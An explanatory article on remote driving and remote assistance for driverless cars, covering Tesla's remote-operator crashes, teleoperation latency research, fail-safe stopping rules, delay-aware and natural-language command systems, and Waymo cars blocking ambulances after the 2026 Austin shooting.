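Sending a worker to a stuck car takes time, and the car may block the road while it waits. Tesla can save time by having an employee drive the car remotely until it is clear. Vay, a Berlin company, uses remote driving for whole journeys. Its remote drivers bring empty cars to customers through ordinary traffic, and the customers then drive the cars themselves. A slow connection delays every turn of the steering wheel when a person is driving remotely, whereas a Waymo car that gets a slow answer to a question usually just waits longer.

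### Tesla's last resort

Tesla's robotaxis normally drive themselves, and remote staff help when a rider or the car asks. In a letter to Senator Markey dated 26 March 2026, Tesla wrote that these staff may also take direct control in rare cases, once every other intervention has failed. Tesla called this a "redundancy measure", according to NDTV's *Tesla Admits Remote Human Operators Control Its Self-Driving Cars*. The staff are Tesla employees who work in Austin and Palo Alto. TechSpot reports from the same letter that they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and that the car then goes no faster than 10 mph.

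The 2 mph limit keeps a remote operator from having to take over a fast-moving car just after connecting. The 10 mph cap limits the damage in a crash, because a car at 10 mph has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. It can also stop within about a metre and a half once the brakes are on.

Tesla calls these employees remote assistance operators, but under SAE International's definitions they are remote drivers while they are controlling the car. They also have more freedom than Waymo's agents using the 2 mph tool, which fixes the steering angles.

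### Five low-speed crashes

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve an ADS. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in the data available in late November. A remote employee was driving in five of them. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* draws on Tesla's accounts of the first three, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Tesla's accounts of the other two, which happened in August.

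| Date | Place | What the employee was doing | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Turning left after the ADS would not go forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Driving after a safety monitor asked for help with navigation | A temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Getting the car out of a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
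| August 2026 | Dallas | Moving forward between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Driving along an alley between a utility pole and a large rubbish container | The container | About 1 mph |

The first two cars had a safety monitor on board but no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The three later crashes caused only property damage.

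Only the last three reports list a remote driver in the driver-type field. The other two mention one only in Tesla's written account, which the company kept confidential until May 2026. All five reports list the ADS as engaged, as Motorhead points out, but this may mean only that the system was on shortly before the crash. If it was still checking for obstacles while the employee drove, it didn't prevent any of the five collisions.

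### Why nobody can calculate a crash rate

Lambert writes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is bound to be true, because a takeover that ends well doesn't produce a crash report. Outsiders can't calculate the crash rate because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff take over. The rate would be one crash in ten takeovers if they have taken over 50 times, but one in 10,000 if they have done so 50,000 times.

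The reports do show that remote employees were driving in almost 12 per cent of Tesla's robotaxi crashes. If they drove 1 per cent of the distance (an invented figure), they would have about 13 times as many crashes per mile as the software. That comparison would be unfair to them, because they take over in places where the software gets stuck. A driver in the seat might also scrape something while squeezing between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. A private motorist who nudges a rubbish container at 1 mph probably doesn't report it.

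Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. This is not evidence that advice is safer than remote driving, because agents at those companies give advice and don't drive. If an agent's wrong answer led to a crash, the report would still list the software as the driver.

### From the camera to the wheels

Remote driving is a feedback loop between the car and the driver. The car sends compressed video to the driver's screen, as it does in remote assistance. When the driver turns the wheel or presses a pedal, the command travels back over the network to the car's computer, which operates the steering, throttle or brakes. The driver sees the result in the next video frames. Senator Markey's office warned in its February 2026 letter to the companies that what a remote operator sees and hears "may already be out of date".

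Engineers measure the loop's delay in two parts. "Glass-to-glass" delay runs from when something happens in front of the camera to when it appears on the driver's screen. "Motion-to-motion" delay runs from when the driver's steering wheel moves to when the wheel in the car moves. Neither includes the time the driver takes to react.

Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2025), in *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the second part on a research car at the University of Luxembourg. They fixed a magnet to each steering wheel and placed a sensor beside it. When a magnet passed its sensor, a small computer recorded the time. They synchronized the two computers' clocks over the internet to within about a third of a millisecond on average. The median delay ranged from 768 to 931 milliseconds, depending on the network and whether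 the car was moving.

The team improved the method a few months later in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the magnets with gyroscopes, which register when a wheel starts to turn. As soon as the car's wheel moved, a small light in front of the camera came on, and a light sensor on the driver's screen recorded when it appeared there. GPS signals synchronized the clocks. The method was accurate to about four milliseconds.

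On a commercial 5G network, the median delay was 311 milliseconds from wheel to wheel, 190 from camera to screen, and 498 in total. On 4G the total was 516. The team attributes the much longer delays of 2025 largely to the magnets, which had to reach a fixed point, so any lag in the car's steering counted as delay. But a driver needs the wheels to reach the right angle, not just start turning, so the newer figure may understate how long the car takes to do what the driver wants.

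The 5G tests also gave approximate averages for each stage.

| Stage | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Camera captures the picture and passes it on | About 120 ms |
| Car's computer processes the picture | 39 ms |
| Network carries it to the driver | 15 ms |
| Driver's computer processes it | 11 ms |
| Screen shows it | 8 ms |
| Driver's steering wheel reports its position | 5 ms |
| Computers at both ends process the command | 20 ms |
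| Network carries it to the car | 10 ms |
| Car's steering responds | About 270 ms |

The network accounts for only about 25 of the 500 milliseconds of delay, so a faster camera and a faster steering motor would help far more than a faster network. But the team estimated the camera and steering delays by subtracting the stages it could measure from the total, so those two figures also include any delay it missed.

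The car was parked during these tests because cables connected the instruments to it. Tyres are harder to steer when a car is standing still, and in the 2025 tests the steering responded about 160 milliseconds sooner when the car was moving. The delay in normal driving may therefore be somewhat shorter. The tests did not measure the brakes, which may respond faster or slower than the steering.

A Hungarian trial also suggests that equipment matters more than the network. In *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles*, Krecht, Budai and colleagues (2023) describe a demonstration in which someone drove a car from about 150 kilometres away over a private 5G network. Signals took about 30 milliseconds to make the round trip, slightly longer than in Luxembourg, but the total delay, including software and the car's controls, was only about 120 milliseconds. If both teams counted the same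 stages, the Hungarian equipment responded about five times as fast. Krecht and colleagues don't explain how they measured the total, so it may leave out part of the camera's delay. They consider the total delay short enough for driving at city speeds.

Distance adds little delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so it would take about 13 milliseconds to travel from Palo Alto to Houston through a straight cable. Real cables are longer, and equipment along the way adds more delay.

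### How far the car goes in the meantime

A car travelling at 10 mph covers about 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay. At 50 km/h, it covers 4.2 metres.

| Speed | 120 ms | 300 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |
| 10 mph | 0.5 m | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.7 m | 4.2 m | 6.9 m |

These distances add to how far the car travels while the driver reacts. Suppose a child runs into the road, the driver takes a second and a half to react, and the car then brakes hard on a dry surface. With the driver in the car, it stops in about 8 metres from 10 mph and 35 metres from 50 km/h. With a remote driver and a total delay of 500 milliseconds, it stops in about 10 metres from 10 mph and 42 metres from 50 km/h, and the extra 7 metres at the higher speed is longer than most cars.

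### Steering by an old picture

A late brake command adds a fixed distance to the stop, but late steering can make a car weave. If the car drifts left and the remote driver steers right, the car has already passed the middle of its lane by the time the video shows it there, and the driver has to steer back to the left.

A simple model shows when this gets out of hand. Let y be the car's distance from the middle of the lane, and let the driver correct it at a rate k, using information that is τ seconds old:

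y′(t) = −k × y(t − τ).

If k × τ is below about 0.37, the car returns smoothly to the middle of its lane. Between 0.37 and about 1.57, it overshoots, but the swings get smaller. Above 1.57, the swings grow until the car leaves the lane.

Without delay, a driver with a k of 2 per second would remove most of an error within half a second. With the Hungarian delay of 120 milliseconds, k × τ is 0.24 and the car returns smoothly. With 500 milliseconds, k × τ is 1 and the car weaves before it settles. Provost and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the whole loop takes roughly a full second, which makes k × τ 2, and the driver loses control. The driver can prevent this by correcting more gently, since halving k brings k × τ back to 1. Driving more slowly also lowers k, because a given turn of the wheel then moves the car sideways less quickly.

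Steering a real car is harder than in this model, because turning the wheel changes the car's direction first and its position only later. The driver's reaction time also adds to τ. But people can look ahead and begin a turn early, which the model's driver can't.

Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, found a similar collapse in a driving simulator. A computer program steered a car along winding and straight roads at a target speed of 30 km/h, using only delayed video. They ran 180 trials under six combinations of delay. With a video delay of 150 milliseconds and no command delay, the car completed every route. With a video delay of 225 milliseconds, it completed fewer than half. Adding a command delay made it fail sooner.

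At 30 km/h, the car travels only about 60 centimetres in those extra 75 milliseconds, so the repeated corrections caused the failure, not the distance itself. The same threshold doesn't necessarily apply to people. The program had the advantage of no human reaction time, but it couldn't learn to steer early to make up for the delayed picture. Khalil and Kwon also kept each delay constant and lost no data, so driving over a real network would have been harder.

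Researchers often treat 300 milliseconds as the delay at which remote driving becomes difficult. In a 2019 simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, people drove worse with a delay of about that length. The Luxembourg team's two papers mention other limits. One is a recommended maximum of 170 milliseconds, from a 2007 review of remotely controlled robots. Another comes from a 2002 study of multiplayer computer games, in which performance began to decline at 100 milliseconds and became unacceptable at 500. The papers also cite 400 milliseconds, which they credit to a separate 2019 study of mobile networks by Neumeier. None of these is a safety limit for cars. A delay that a driver can manage at 10 mph on an empty street may be far too long at about 30 mph on a busy road.

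Newer experiments have tested delays of this size and longer. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), participants steered a mobile robot along a route with six delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds while researchers recorded their brain activity. They had practised only without a delay, so the results apply more to beginners than to trained remote drivers, who would have learned to allow for it.

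*A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) describes tests in which people drove a vehicle over a real wireless network. Commands took about 100 milliseconds to reach the vehicle, and its signals took about 300 to reach the driver. The researchers then increased the command delay to as much as 500 milliseconds, for a total delay of about 800. They compared ordinary remote driving with their own system, but the test vehicle doesn't move like a full-size car.

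### What an average delay leaves out

A driver can get used to a constant delay by starting each turn a little early. This is much harder if the delay keeps changing, because the right moment to start also changes. In two sets of 2025 tests with the Luxembourg car moving at about 10 km/h, 1.4 per cent of the steering delays in one set and 5.4 per cent in the other were longer than a second. At 50 km/h, a car covers almost 14 metres in one second.

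Software can smooth out the variation by holding back pictures that arrive early. If pictures take between 60 and 160 milliseconds to arrive, for example, the driver's computer can show each one 160 milliseconds after it left the car. The video then runs evenly, but nearly every picture appears later than it could have. Pictures that take longer than 160 milliseconds or never arrive still cause gaps.

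Even with no delay, a remote driver, like a remote agent, misses much of what someone in the car would see and feel. Flat video makes it harder to judge a narrow gap, for example. In the Austin crash of July 2025, someone in the driving seat would have felt the front wheels climb the kerb before the car reached the fence. A remote driver might notice only a jolt in the picture. With the Luxembourg car's delays, a car at 8 mph would travel another 1.8 metres before the driver's response took effect, not counting reaction time.

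Tesla's slowest crashes probably had more to do with what the employees could see than with delay. At 0.4 mph, a car moves only nine centimetres in half a second. That could matter in a very tight gap, but an employee with a good view could stop and look again. The tree stump in Houston was hidden, so a faster link wouldn't have revealed it. Delay is a more plausible cause of the crashes at 8 and 9 mph, though Tesla hasn't published the delay in any of the five cases. A 10 mph cap reduces the harm from these errors but does little to prevent them.

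### Vay at road speed

Vay's remote drivers sit at a station with a steering wheel and pedals. They drive at the speed of surrounding traffic, so they can't rely on low speed to limit the harm from a mistake. Vay's safeguards include connections over more than one mobile network and an automatic stop if the link fails.

The simplest way to use two networks is to send every picture and command over both and use whichever copy arrives first. Suppose the car sends 30 pictures a second and each network delivers one picture in 50 too late. With one network, the driver gets a late picture about every two seconds. With two, both copies are late only once in 2,500 pictures, or about every 83 seconds, provided the networks' delays are independent. Krecht and colleagues describe another method, which splits one connection over several paths and favours the fastest or least congested. It needs less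 capacity than sending everything twice, but a picture can still arrive late if its path suddenly slows.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that backup networks can't guarantee a connection, because the connection depends on phone masts and other people's network use, neither of which the company controls. Ole Hans, a co-author, works at Vay.

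A company can also choose its roads carefully. In earlier work, Hans and others set out a procedure for opening a new area to remotely driven cars. The company first checks features such as speed limits, then predicts how often the connection will fail, and tests the network, the cars and the drivers. It keeps monitoring the area and takes the vehicle out of normal operation if something changes.

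The procedure relies partly on prediction because proving reliability by driving takes a long time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the link fails less than once in 10,000 kilometres, a company would have to drive about 30,000 kilometres without a failure. The result would hold only for similar roads and network traffic.

When the link fails, the car has to stop without its driver, and it is difficult to choose how hard it should brake. Braking hard from 50 km/h, it can stop in about 14 metres. A driver behind who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid hitting it. If the car brakes less than half as hard, a gap of about six metres is enough, but the car travels 32 metres with nobody watching the road.

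Several members of Brettin's team had earlier simulated a remotely driven car losing its connection on a city street and braking in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that braking this way can be unsafe. A British guidance document, BSI Flex 1886, similarly describes stopping in a straight line as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios". On a bend, a car that brakes without steering may also leave its lane.

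Other researchers have proposed that the remote driver always keep enough clear road ahead for the car to stop if the link fails. At 50 km/h, a car that takes 300 milliseconds to detect the failure and then brakes hard needs about 18 metres. This protects whoever is in front, unless someone steps into that space after the link fails, but it does not protect the driver behind.

### Driving only where the car can stop itself

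Brettin and colleagues propose a stricter rule, that a person should drive a car remotely only in places and conditions where the car could reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the link. The rule would also cover remote assistance. It moves the safety requirement from the network to the car, the only one of the two that the company can control.

They explain the need for it with a car whose ADS can't handle construction sites. The car reaches one and calls a remote driver, who begins to steer it through. Halfway along, the link fails. Nobody can rely on the ADS to take over and find a safe stopping place, because it wasn't designed for construction sites. Since the car calls a remote driver when its ADS can't handle a situation, it is most likely to need a backup where the ADS is least reliable.

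Their answer is a separate onboard system that only has to bring the car to a safe stop. It would have to detect its surroundings and choose a low-risk path, because braking blindly wouldn't count as a safe stop. But it wouldn't have to complete the trip, so it could be simpler than a full ADS. At a construction site, for example, it might not need to work out which lane the cones close or whose turn it is to go, only where it could stop without hitting anyone.

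The area open to remote driving could then be larger than the area where the ADS drives alone, but it would still have limits. As the car approached a limit, the remote driver could hand control back to the ADS if the ADS was able to drive there. Otherwise, the car would stop while it was still safe to do so. A car that crossed the limit unnoticed would have no reliable backup. Brettin and colleagues would consider exceptions only in cases such as natural disasters, war zones or a person in immediate danger.

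Under the rule, the company would no longer have to prove the network almost perfectly reliable before anyone could drive. The network would still matter, since a service whose cars kept stopping would be useless. German rules already require remotely driven cars to have a manoeuvre of this kind but don't specify its design.

The hard part is building the stopping system. Construction sites are difficult for an ADS partly because they contain workers, trenches and temporary barriers, and the stopping system, though simpler, would have to recognise these too. The proposal sets out what the system must achieve but not how to build it, so we can't tell from it how much larger the permitted area would be in practice. If the system needed nearly all the abilities of a full ADS, remote driving would add few places where the cars could operate.

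Tesla's 10 mph cap makes the rule easier to satisfy in many places. If the link fails while an employee is getting a car out of a dead-end road, the car can brake within a metre and a half and is usually no worse off than before. But a car that had been waiting beside a railway crossing would be much worse off if the link failed while it was on the tracks.

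## An experiment in instructions that stay safe after a delay

A remote agent can tell a car to change lanes and leave the steering to the ADS. This avoids the constant corrections that make remote driving so sensitive to delay, but the command can still arrive too late. Another vehicle may fill the gap in the next lane while the agent judges it from a picture, decides and presses a button. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that shows the agent which commands will still be safe when the car acts on them. The name stands for "latency-aware visual question answering", in which the car sends a picture with a question and the agent picks an answer.

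### Answers that go out of date

In LAVQA, the car sends the agent a question when its planning software is very uncertain or when the risk of hitting another road user is rising. The software fills in a template to create a question such as "Can I turn before the pedestrian reaches the crosswalk?", and the agent chooses between "turn" and "stop". Other answers may be a lane change or a point on the road for the car to drive towards. Xie and colleagues list eight common questions whose right answer can change while the agent is replying. For example, it may be safe to pass a parked truck when the agent looks at the picture, but not by the time the car pulls out.

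Let t be the moment when the agent judges the scene, and τ the delay before the car acts on the command. This delay includes the agent's thinking time as well as the network's. The safety of a command a is

S(a, τ) = P(the car does not overlap any other road user at time t + τ),

which is the probability of no collision when the car carries out the command. The command counts as safe if

S(a, τ) > 1 − λ,

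where λ is a threshold chosen in advance, the collision risk that the system will tolerate. With λ at 0.05, the probability of no collision has to be above 95 per cent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driverless car is stuck behind a lorry and an agent is considering moving it into the next lane. Another car in that lane is 25 metres behind the space the driverless car would fill. The other car's predicted speed is 10 metres per second (about 22 mph), with a standard deviation of 2, so its real speed is within 2 metres per second of the prediction about two-thirds of the time. The threshold λ is 0.05.

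| Delay | Average distance the other car still has to go | Chance that it has reached the space | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 20 m | Almost none | Yes |
| 1.5 seconds | 10 m | 0.04% | Yes |
| 2 seconds | 5 m | 11% | No |
| 2.5 seconds | 0 m | 50% | No |

The lane change is acceptable if the agent answers after half a second, and the risk is still well within the limit after a second and a half. The risk then rises so suddenly that it is well over the limit by two seconds.

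The formula compares the vehicles' positions at only one moment, but a lane change takes a few seconds. In the example, a car that starts to move over after half a second may still be crossing into the lane at two seconds, when the other car could be there too. On a real road, the system would have to repeat the check for every moment until the lane change was complete.

### Predicting where everyone will be

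To calculate the probability of a collision, LAVQA needs a prediction of how other road users will move. An approaching car may go straight on or turn, so the design allows for several possible futures, each with a probability and a bell-shaped spread of positions. Suppose the car has a 70 per cent chance of going straight on, with a 10 per cent risk of collision, and a 30 per cent chance of turning, with a 60 per cent risk. The total risk is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the system considered only the more likely future.

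For their experiment, Xie and colleagues used an extended Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates a vehicle's position and speed, corrects the estimate with each new measurement and projects it forward. They acknowledge that it may not predict abrupt turns reliably. When there are several other road users, the calculation covers only the nearest one, which may be a pedestrian waiting on the kerb rather than a fast car that is farther away but more dangerous.

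The agent sees the result as colours over an overhead view of the street. The software divides the road into a grid and works out the highest collision risk in each square for a car that is there after the delay. Dangerous squares are red and safe ones green. In the paper's illustrations, which use delays from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, the green area shrinks or shifts as the delay grows. An agent who expects to take two seconds can therefore choose a command that stays in the green for that long, without imagining where everyone will be.

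### A test with a simulated agent

Xie and colleagues ran the experiment in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car had to merge into a lane with an oncoming vehicle, turn right across another vehicle's path, or turn left in front of one. It drove straight for five seconds, spent two and a half seconds on the manoeuvre, then drove straight for another two seconds. They ran 100 trials of each configuration, with random starting positions and speeds.

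A program stood in for the agent, and no people took part. Its only rule was to withhold the turn if the collision risk it received was above 0.3, in which case the car braked. The only comparison method used the current scene and assumed that the answer would take effect at once. Under both methods, the car kept driving along its path until the answer arrived.

| Manoeuvre | Delay | Collisions when ignoring the delay | Collisions with LAVQA |
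|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 200 ms | 100% | 16.0% |
| Merge | 300 ms | 100% | 37.0% |
| Merge | 400 ms | 100% | 66.0% |
| Right turn | 200 ms | 80.8% | 9.0% |
| Right turn | 300 ms | 82.8% | 34.0% |
| Right turn | 400 ms | 97.3% | 72.8% |
| Left turn | 200 ms | 49.0% | 12.0% |
| Left turn | 300 ms | 46.0% | 16.3% |
| Left turn | 400 ms | 53.8% | 37.1% |

The paper's table reverses the 49.0 and 46.0, but its text and calculated ratios support the order given here.

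LAVQA reduced collisions in every case. The headline figure, a nearly ninefold reduction, comes from the right turn with a 200-millisecond delay. With a 400-millisecond delay, the car still crashed in almost three-quarters of its right turns. LAVQA allows for the delay but doesn't shorten it, and the car keeps moving during it. If the car covers the 90 metres before the turn in the five seconds of straight driving, it averages about 40 mph and travels another seven metres in 400 milliseconds.

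The results don't include how often the car completed its turn or braked unnecessarily. A system that refused every turn would also have had few collisions, so we can't tell from the figures whether LAVQA picks good moments to turn. The threshold is also worrying because a λ of 0.3 permits a turn with a collision risk of 29 per cent. A stricter threshold might have prevented more crashes but caused more needless stops.

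No human could answer as fast as the simulated agent. People need about 200 milliseconds to react to a light coming on, and the Luxembourg car's equipment added about 500 milliseconds to any reaction time. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml timed 18 people resolving recorded driving problems, which took 28 to 36 seconds on average, depending on the method. A yes or no should take less time, but probably still well over a second. A prediction of traffic half a minute ahead would be worthless.

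It is therefore unknown whether the coloured map would help people on real roads, or whether they would trust the green areas too much. Colley and colleagues' roadworks study had the opposite limitation, with 23 participants but no delay. An experiment with both people and realistic delays would be more informative than either study. It should also include a car that slows down or stops while it waits, as Motional's cars usually do.

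The simulated agent's task also didn't need a person, because it only involved comparing a number with a threshold, which the car's own computer could do without waiting for the network. A person is more useful for judging what the prediction leaves out, such as whether an oncoming driver is waving the car through. The safety condition might be more useful inside the car, where the ADS could check it again with current sensor data when the answer arrives.

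### Commands in ordinary language

In LAVQA, the remote agent chooses from a short list of answers, each corresponding to one action. Passengers are more likely to say "I'm late" or "let that car in", and researchers are building driving models that accept such commands. Most of this work is about passengers, but a remote agent could type or speak the same words. The car has to obey reasonable commands, refuse dangerous ones, and delay reasonable ones that would be dangerous at that moment.

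*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) separates deciding whether to accept a passenger's spoken command from deciding how to carry it out. A model called Jev first estimates the probability that the command asks the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law. The car refuses the command if this probability is 80 per cent or more, and holds it for clarification if the probability is between 20 and 80 per cent. If the car accepts the command, a second model predicts every half second how nearby vehicles would move over the next two seconds if the car changed lanes, sped up, slowed down or carried on. Jev then picks the safe action that best fits the request.

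The researchers tried 138 commands in English and Chinese. Jev blocked all 23 unsafe ones, which included tailgating and running a red light, and none of the 105 safe ones. The other ten were borderline, such as "Stay glued to the bumper of the car ahead", which it held for clarification. In simulated motorway merging, the car did what the passenger wanted in 93 per cent of trials. Adding the predictions cut collisions from 26.0 to 2.4 per cent. Simply assuming that other vehicles would keep their speed and direction reduced them to 2.8 per cent, so most of the benefit came from making any prediction at all.

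In one test with recorded freeway traffic, a passenger asked to move into the left lane while another car was approaching in it at about 40 mph. The model predicted a collision within 1.5 seconds, so the car waited 1.5 seconds and then changed lanes. This arrangement largely avoids LAVQA's problem of late commands because the car decides when to carry out the passenger's request.

These results are from simulations and replayed recordings in which the software received every vehicle's exact position instead of estimating it from camera images. There were also only 23 unsafe commands. A system that missed one in eight on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of blocking them all.

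Many commands are safe on one street and dangerous on another. *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a different team than LAVQA, tested how a model handles such commands. The model drives from camera images and written instructions. Before acting, it decides whether to follow the instruction at once, follow it cautiously or override it, and predicts the result of simply obeying.

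SafeDriveVLA carried out 83.0 per cent of instructions about where to go on 210 simulated routes with no traffic, where the car should obey every instruction. The best version of SimLingo, an earlier model, carried out 55.6 per cent and never completed a lane change. On another 150 routes, the team gave instructions that were dangerous in the circumstances, such as keeping a steady speed when something was blocking the lane. SafeDriveVLA had 38 collisions on these routes, compared with 60 for the safest version of SimLingo and 166 for a version set to put instructions first.

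That is still about one collision for every four routes. The model also followed speed instructions poorly, with an average error of nearly 10 mph. But the experiment suggests that prediction can make a model both more obedient and safer. Without prediction, the same model was too cautious with harmless instructions, carrying out only 59.8 per cent of them, and it still had 40 collisions on the dangerous routes.

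Other safeguards reduce obedience more. *Cartender* (2026) describes a filter that cut the share of infeasible instructions a model carried out from 53 to 14 per cent. In a related test, the share of feasible requests that the model fulfilled also fell, from 62 to 44 per cent. The filter gives no explicit refusal, so a passenger might not realise that the car has declined.

Compliance figures can overstate how well a model follows instructions, because a car that always turns left will obey every instruction to turn left. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave models two opposite instructions in the same scene, such as turning left and going straight on. Across six systems, 93.2 per cent of the successes had no matching success with the opposite instruction. The best systems, including SimLingo, completed both in only two of 192 paired tests. The tasks were demanding,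 and some required parking in a particular numbered space, but the result suggests that these models often did what they would have done without the instruction.

You and colleagues also tested six requests that conflicted with safety. One model, LMDrive, stayed safe in five of them but properly refused only two. Across the six systems, 24 trials required the car to find a safe alternative to the request, and it never did. A passenger who asks to stop in a dangerous place needs the car to find a better one nearby, which is harder than ignoring the request.

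### What "go around it" leaves undecided

Suppose a remote agent sends "go around it" to a car that has stopped behind a parked van with a cyclist beside it. "It" could mean the van, the cyclist or both. The command doesn't specify which side to pass on, how much room to leave, whether the car may cross the centre line, or whether it should wait for oncoming traffic. If the van drives off during the delay and a school bus stops in its place, "it" may refer to the bus.

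The early dataset *Talk2Car* (2019) avoided part of this difficulty by allowing only one target object per command, but people don't speak that carefully. *Vision and Language* (2026) gives "right here" and "over there" as examples of phrases that are clear to a person but ambiguous to a model. Even "left" can mean a turn at the junction or a move into the next lane.

A command must mean the same thing to the agent and the car because any judgement of its safety applies to a particular manoeuvre. In LAVQA's formula, a must be the same action at both ends of the link. Suppose passing the van on the left carries a 1 per cent risk of collision and passing on the right carries 20 per cent. If the agent means left but the car goes right one time in ten, the real risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 per cent, almost three times what the agent accepted.

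In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) ran two driving models on the same simulated routes, first with instructions such as "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" and then with vaguer ones such as "Make a turn up ahead". With the vaguer instructions, the average share of the route completed on short routes fell from 75 to 58 per cent for LMDrive and from 81 to 62 per cent for BEVDriver.

Nobody could have known which turn the vague instruction meant, so the lower scores are no surprise. More worryingly, Hamid and colleagues found that LMDrive would make a plausible but wrong manoeuvre, with no visible sign that anything was wrong, rather than stop or ask for clarification. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning also affected the driving. Phrases such as "Just up ahead, take a left" cut LMDrive's completion of short routes to 60 per cent, though rewording slightly improved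 completion on longer routes.

Tandon and colleagues point out that current systems largely assume that instructions are valid and clear. A car could instead repeat a command in different words before acting, much as pilots read back instructions from air traffic control. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one such system, which turns whatever the passenger says into a request to drive faster, drive more carefully or stop, then asks the passenger to confirm it. Allowing only three requests makes misunderstandings easy to catch but severely limits what the passenger can ask for.

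Having to confirm every command would be tiresome, so the car also needs to work out when to ask. *From Intent to Action* (2026) presents 202 test cases for voice commands in cars, and the system should carry out the command immediately in only 41 of them. In others, it should refuse, ask what the person means or request confirmation, as when a passenger in a parked car says "Unlock all doors."

Confirmation also adds delay. In the lane-change example, a 1.5-second confirmation would lengthen an acceptable half-second delay to an unacceptable two seconds. It is safer to settle what the instruction means first and let the car choose when to act.

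A remote agent can give precise instructions more easily than a passenger can, because the agent has a screen. The agent could click on the van, draw a path to its left, permit the car to cross the centre line if the oncoming lane is clear, and set the permission to expire after ten seconds. If the van moved first, the car would discard the command and request a new one.

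## The Austin shooting and how emergency crews move a driverless car

Unlike remote agents, who work through a screen, police officers and paramedics have to deal with a driverless car in the street, often urgently. At about 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a gunman at a bar in downtown Austin killed three people and injured 15 others, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). As ambulances headed for the scene, a Waymo car stopped across Nueces Street and blocked one of them.

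### Under three minutes on Nueces Street

The car was on its way to pick up a rider. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, Waymo said the car had detected a road blockage and begun a U-turn when an ambulance appeared, and that it "briefly yielded". Stopping for an ambulance is usually right, but a car that stops halfway through a U-turn is left sideways across the street.

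According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, a police officer reached the car about 30 seconds into a bystander's video and scanned a code on its side with a phone to contact Waymo. About 30 seconds later, the officer was able to get in. It took nearly another minute to switch off the ADS with Waymo's help and drive the car into a nearby garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes. Axios' earlier report, *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), says the officer talked to the company through the car's speaker system instead.

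The ambulance took another route, and city officials said the blockage didn't affect patient care. But Waymo's figure covers only that car. Minutes later, firefighters found four or five more Waymos lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe streets, with ambulances stuck behind them, according to The Austin Chronicle's report on an April council hearing. Police and fire crews tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, but they moved only after somebody contacted remote assistance.

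### From hand signals to the driver's seat

According to SFMTA, San Francisco's firefighters first use hand signals to direct a driverless car out of their way. If those fail, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the car for a firefighter to drive.

Hand signals need no phone or network, but the car has to recognise that someone is directing traffic, interpret the gesture and put it ahead of the traffic lights. Waymo (2024) listed responding to first responders' hand signals in real time among its cars' features. Austin police lieutenant William White told the hearing that driverless cars had struggled with human traffic control since July 2023 and followed traffic lights more than they followed officers. Obeying the lights can't fully explain what happened at Guadalupe Street, because the light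 went through several cycles while the crews were waving. The cars may have been yielding to the emergency vehicles around them. Waymo has explained the cars' behaviour that night to the city only in confidence.

A driverless car can also move when officers want it to stay still. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers stopped traffic on a freeway near San Francisco so workers could clear debris. A Waymo edged towards a gap near the patrol cars until the officers closed it, as Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

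To talk to the company, crews need a working connection, an available employee and a street quiet enough for both people to hear. They can also phone a hotline. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) asks callers to identify themselves, their agency and the car, and to give its location if they can. Crews can also connect by scanning a code on the side windows with their own phones, but they have to walk up to the car to do so. An ordinary remote agent who receives a crew's request has to pass it to the Event Response Team.

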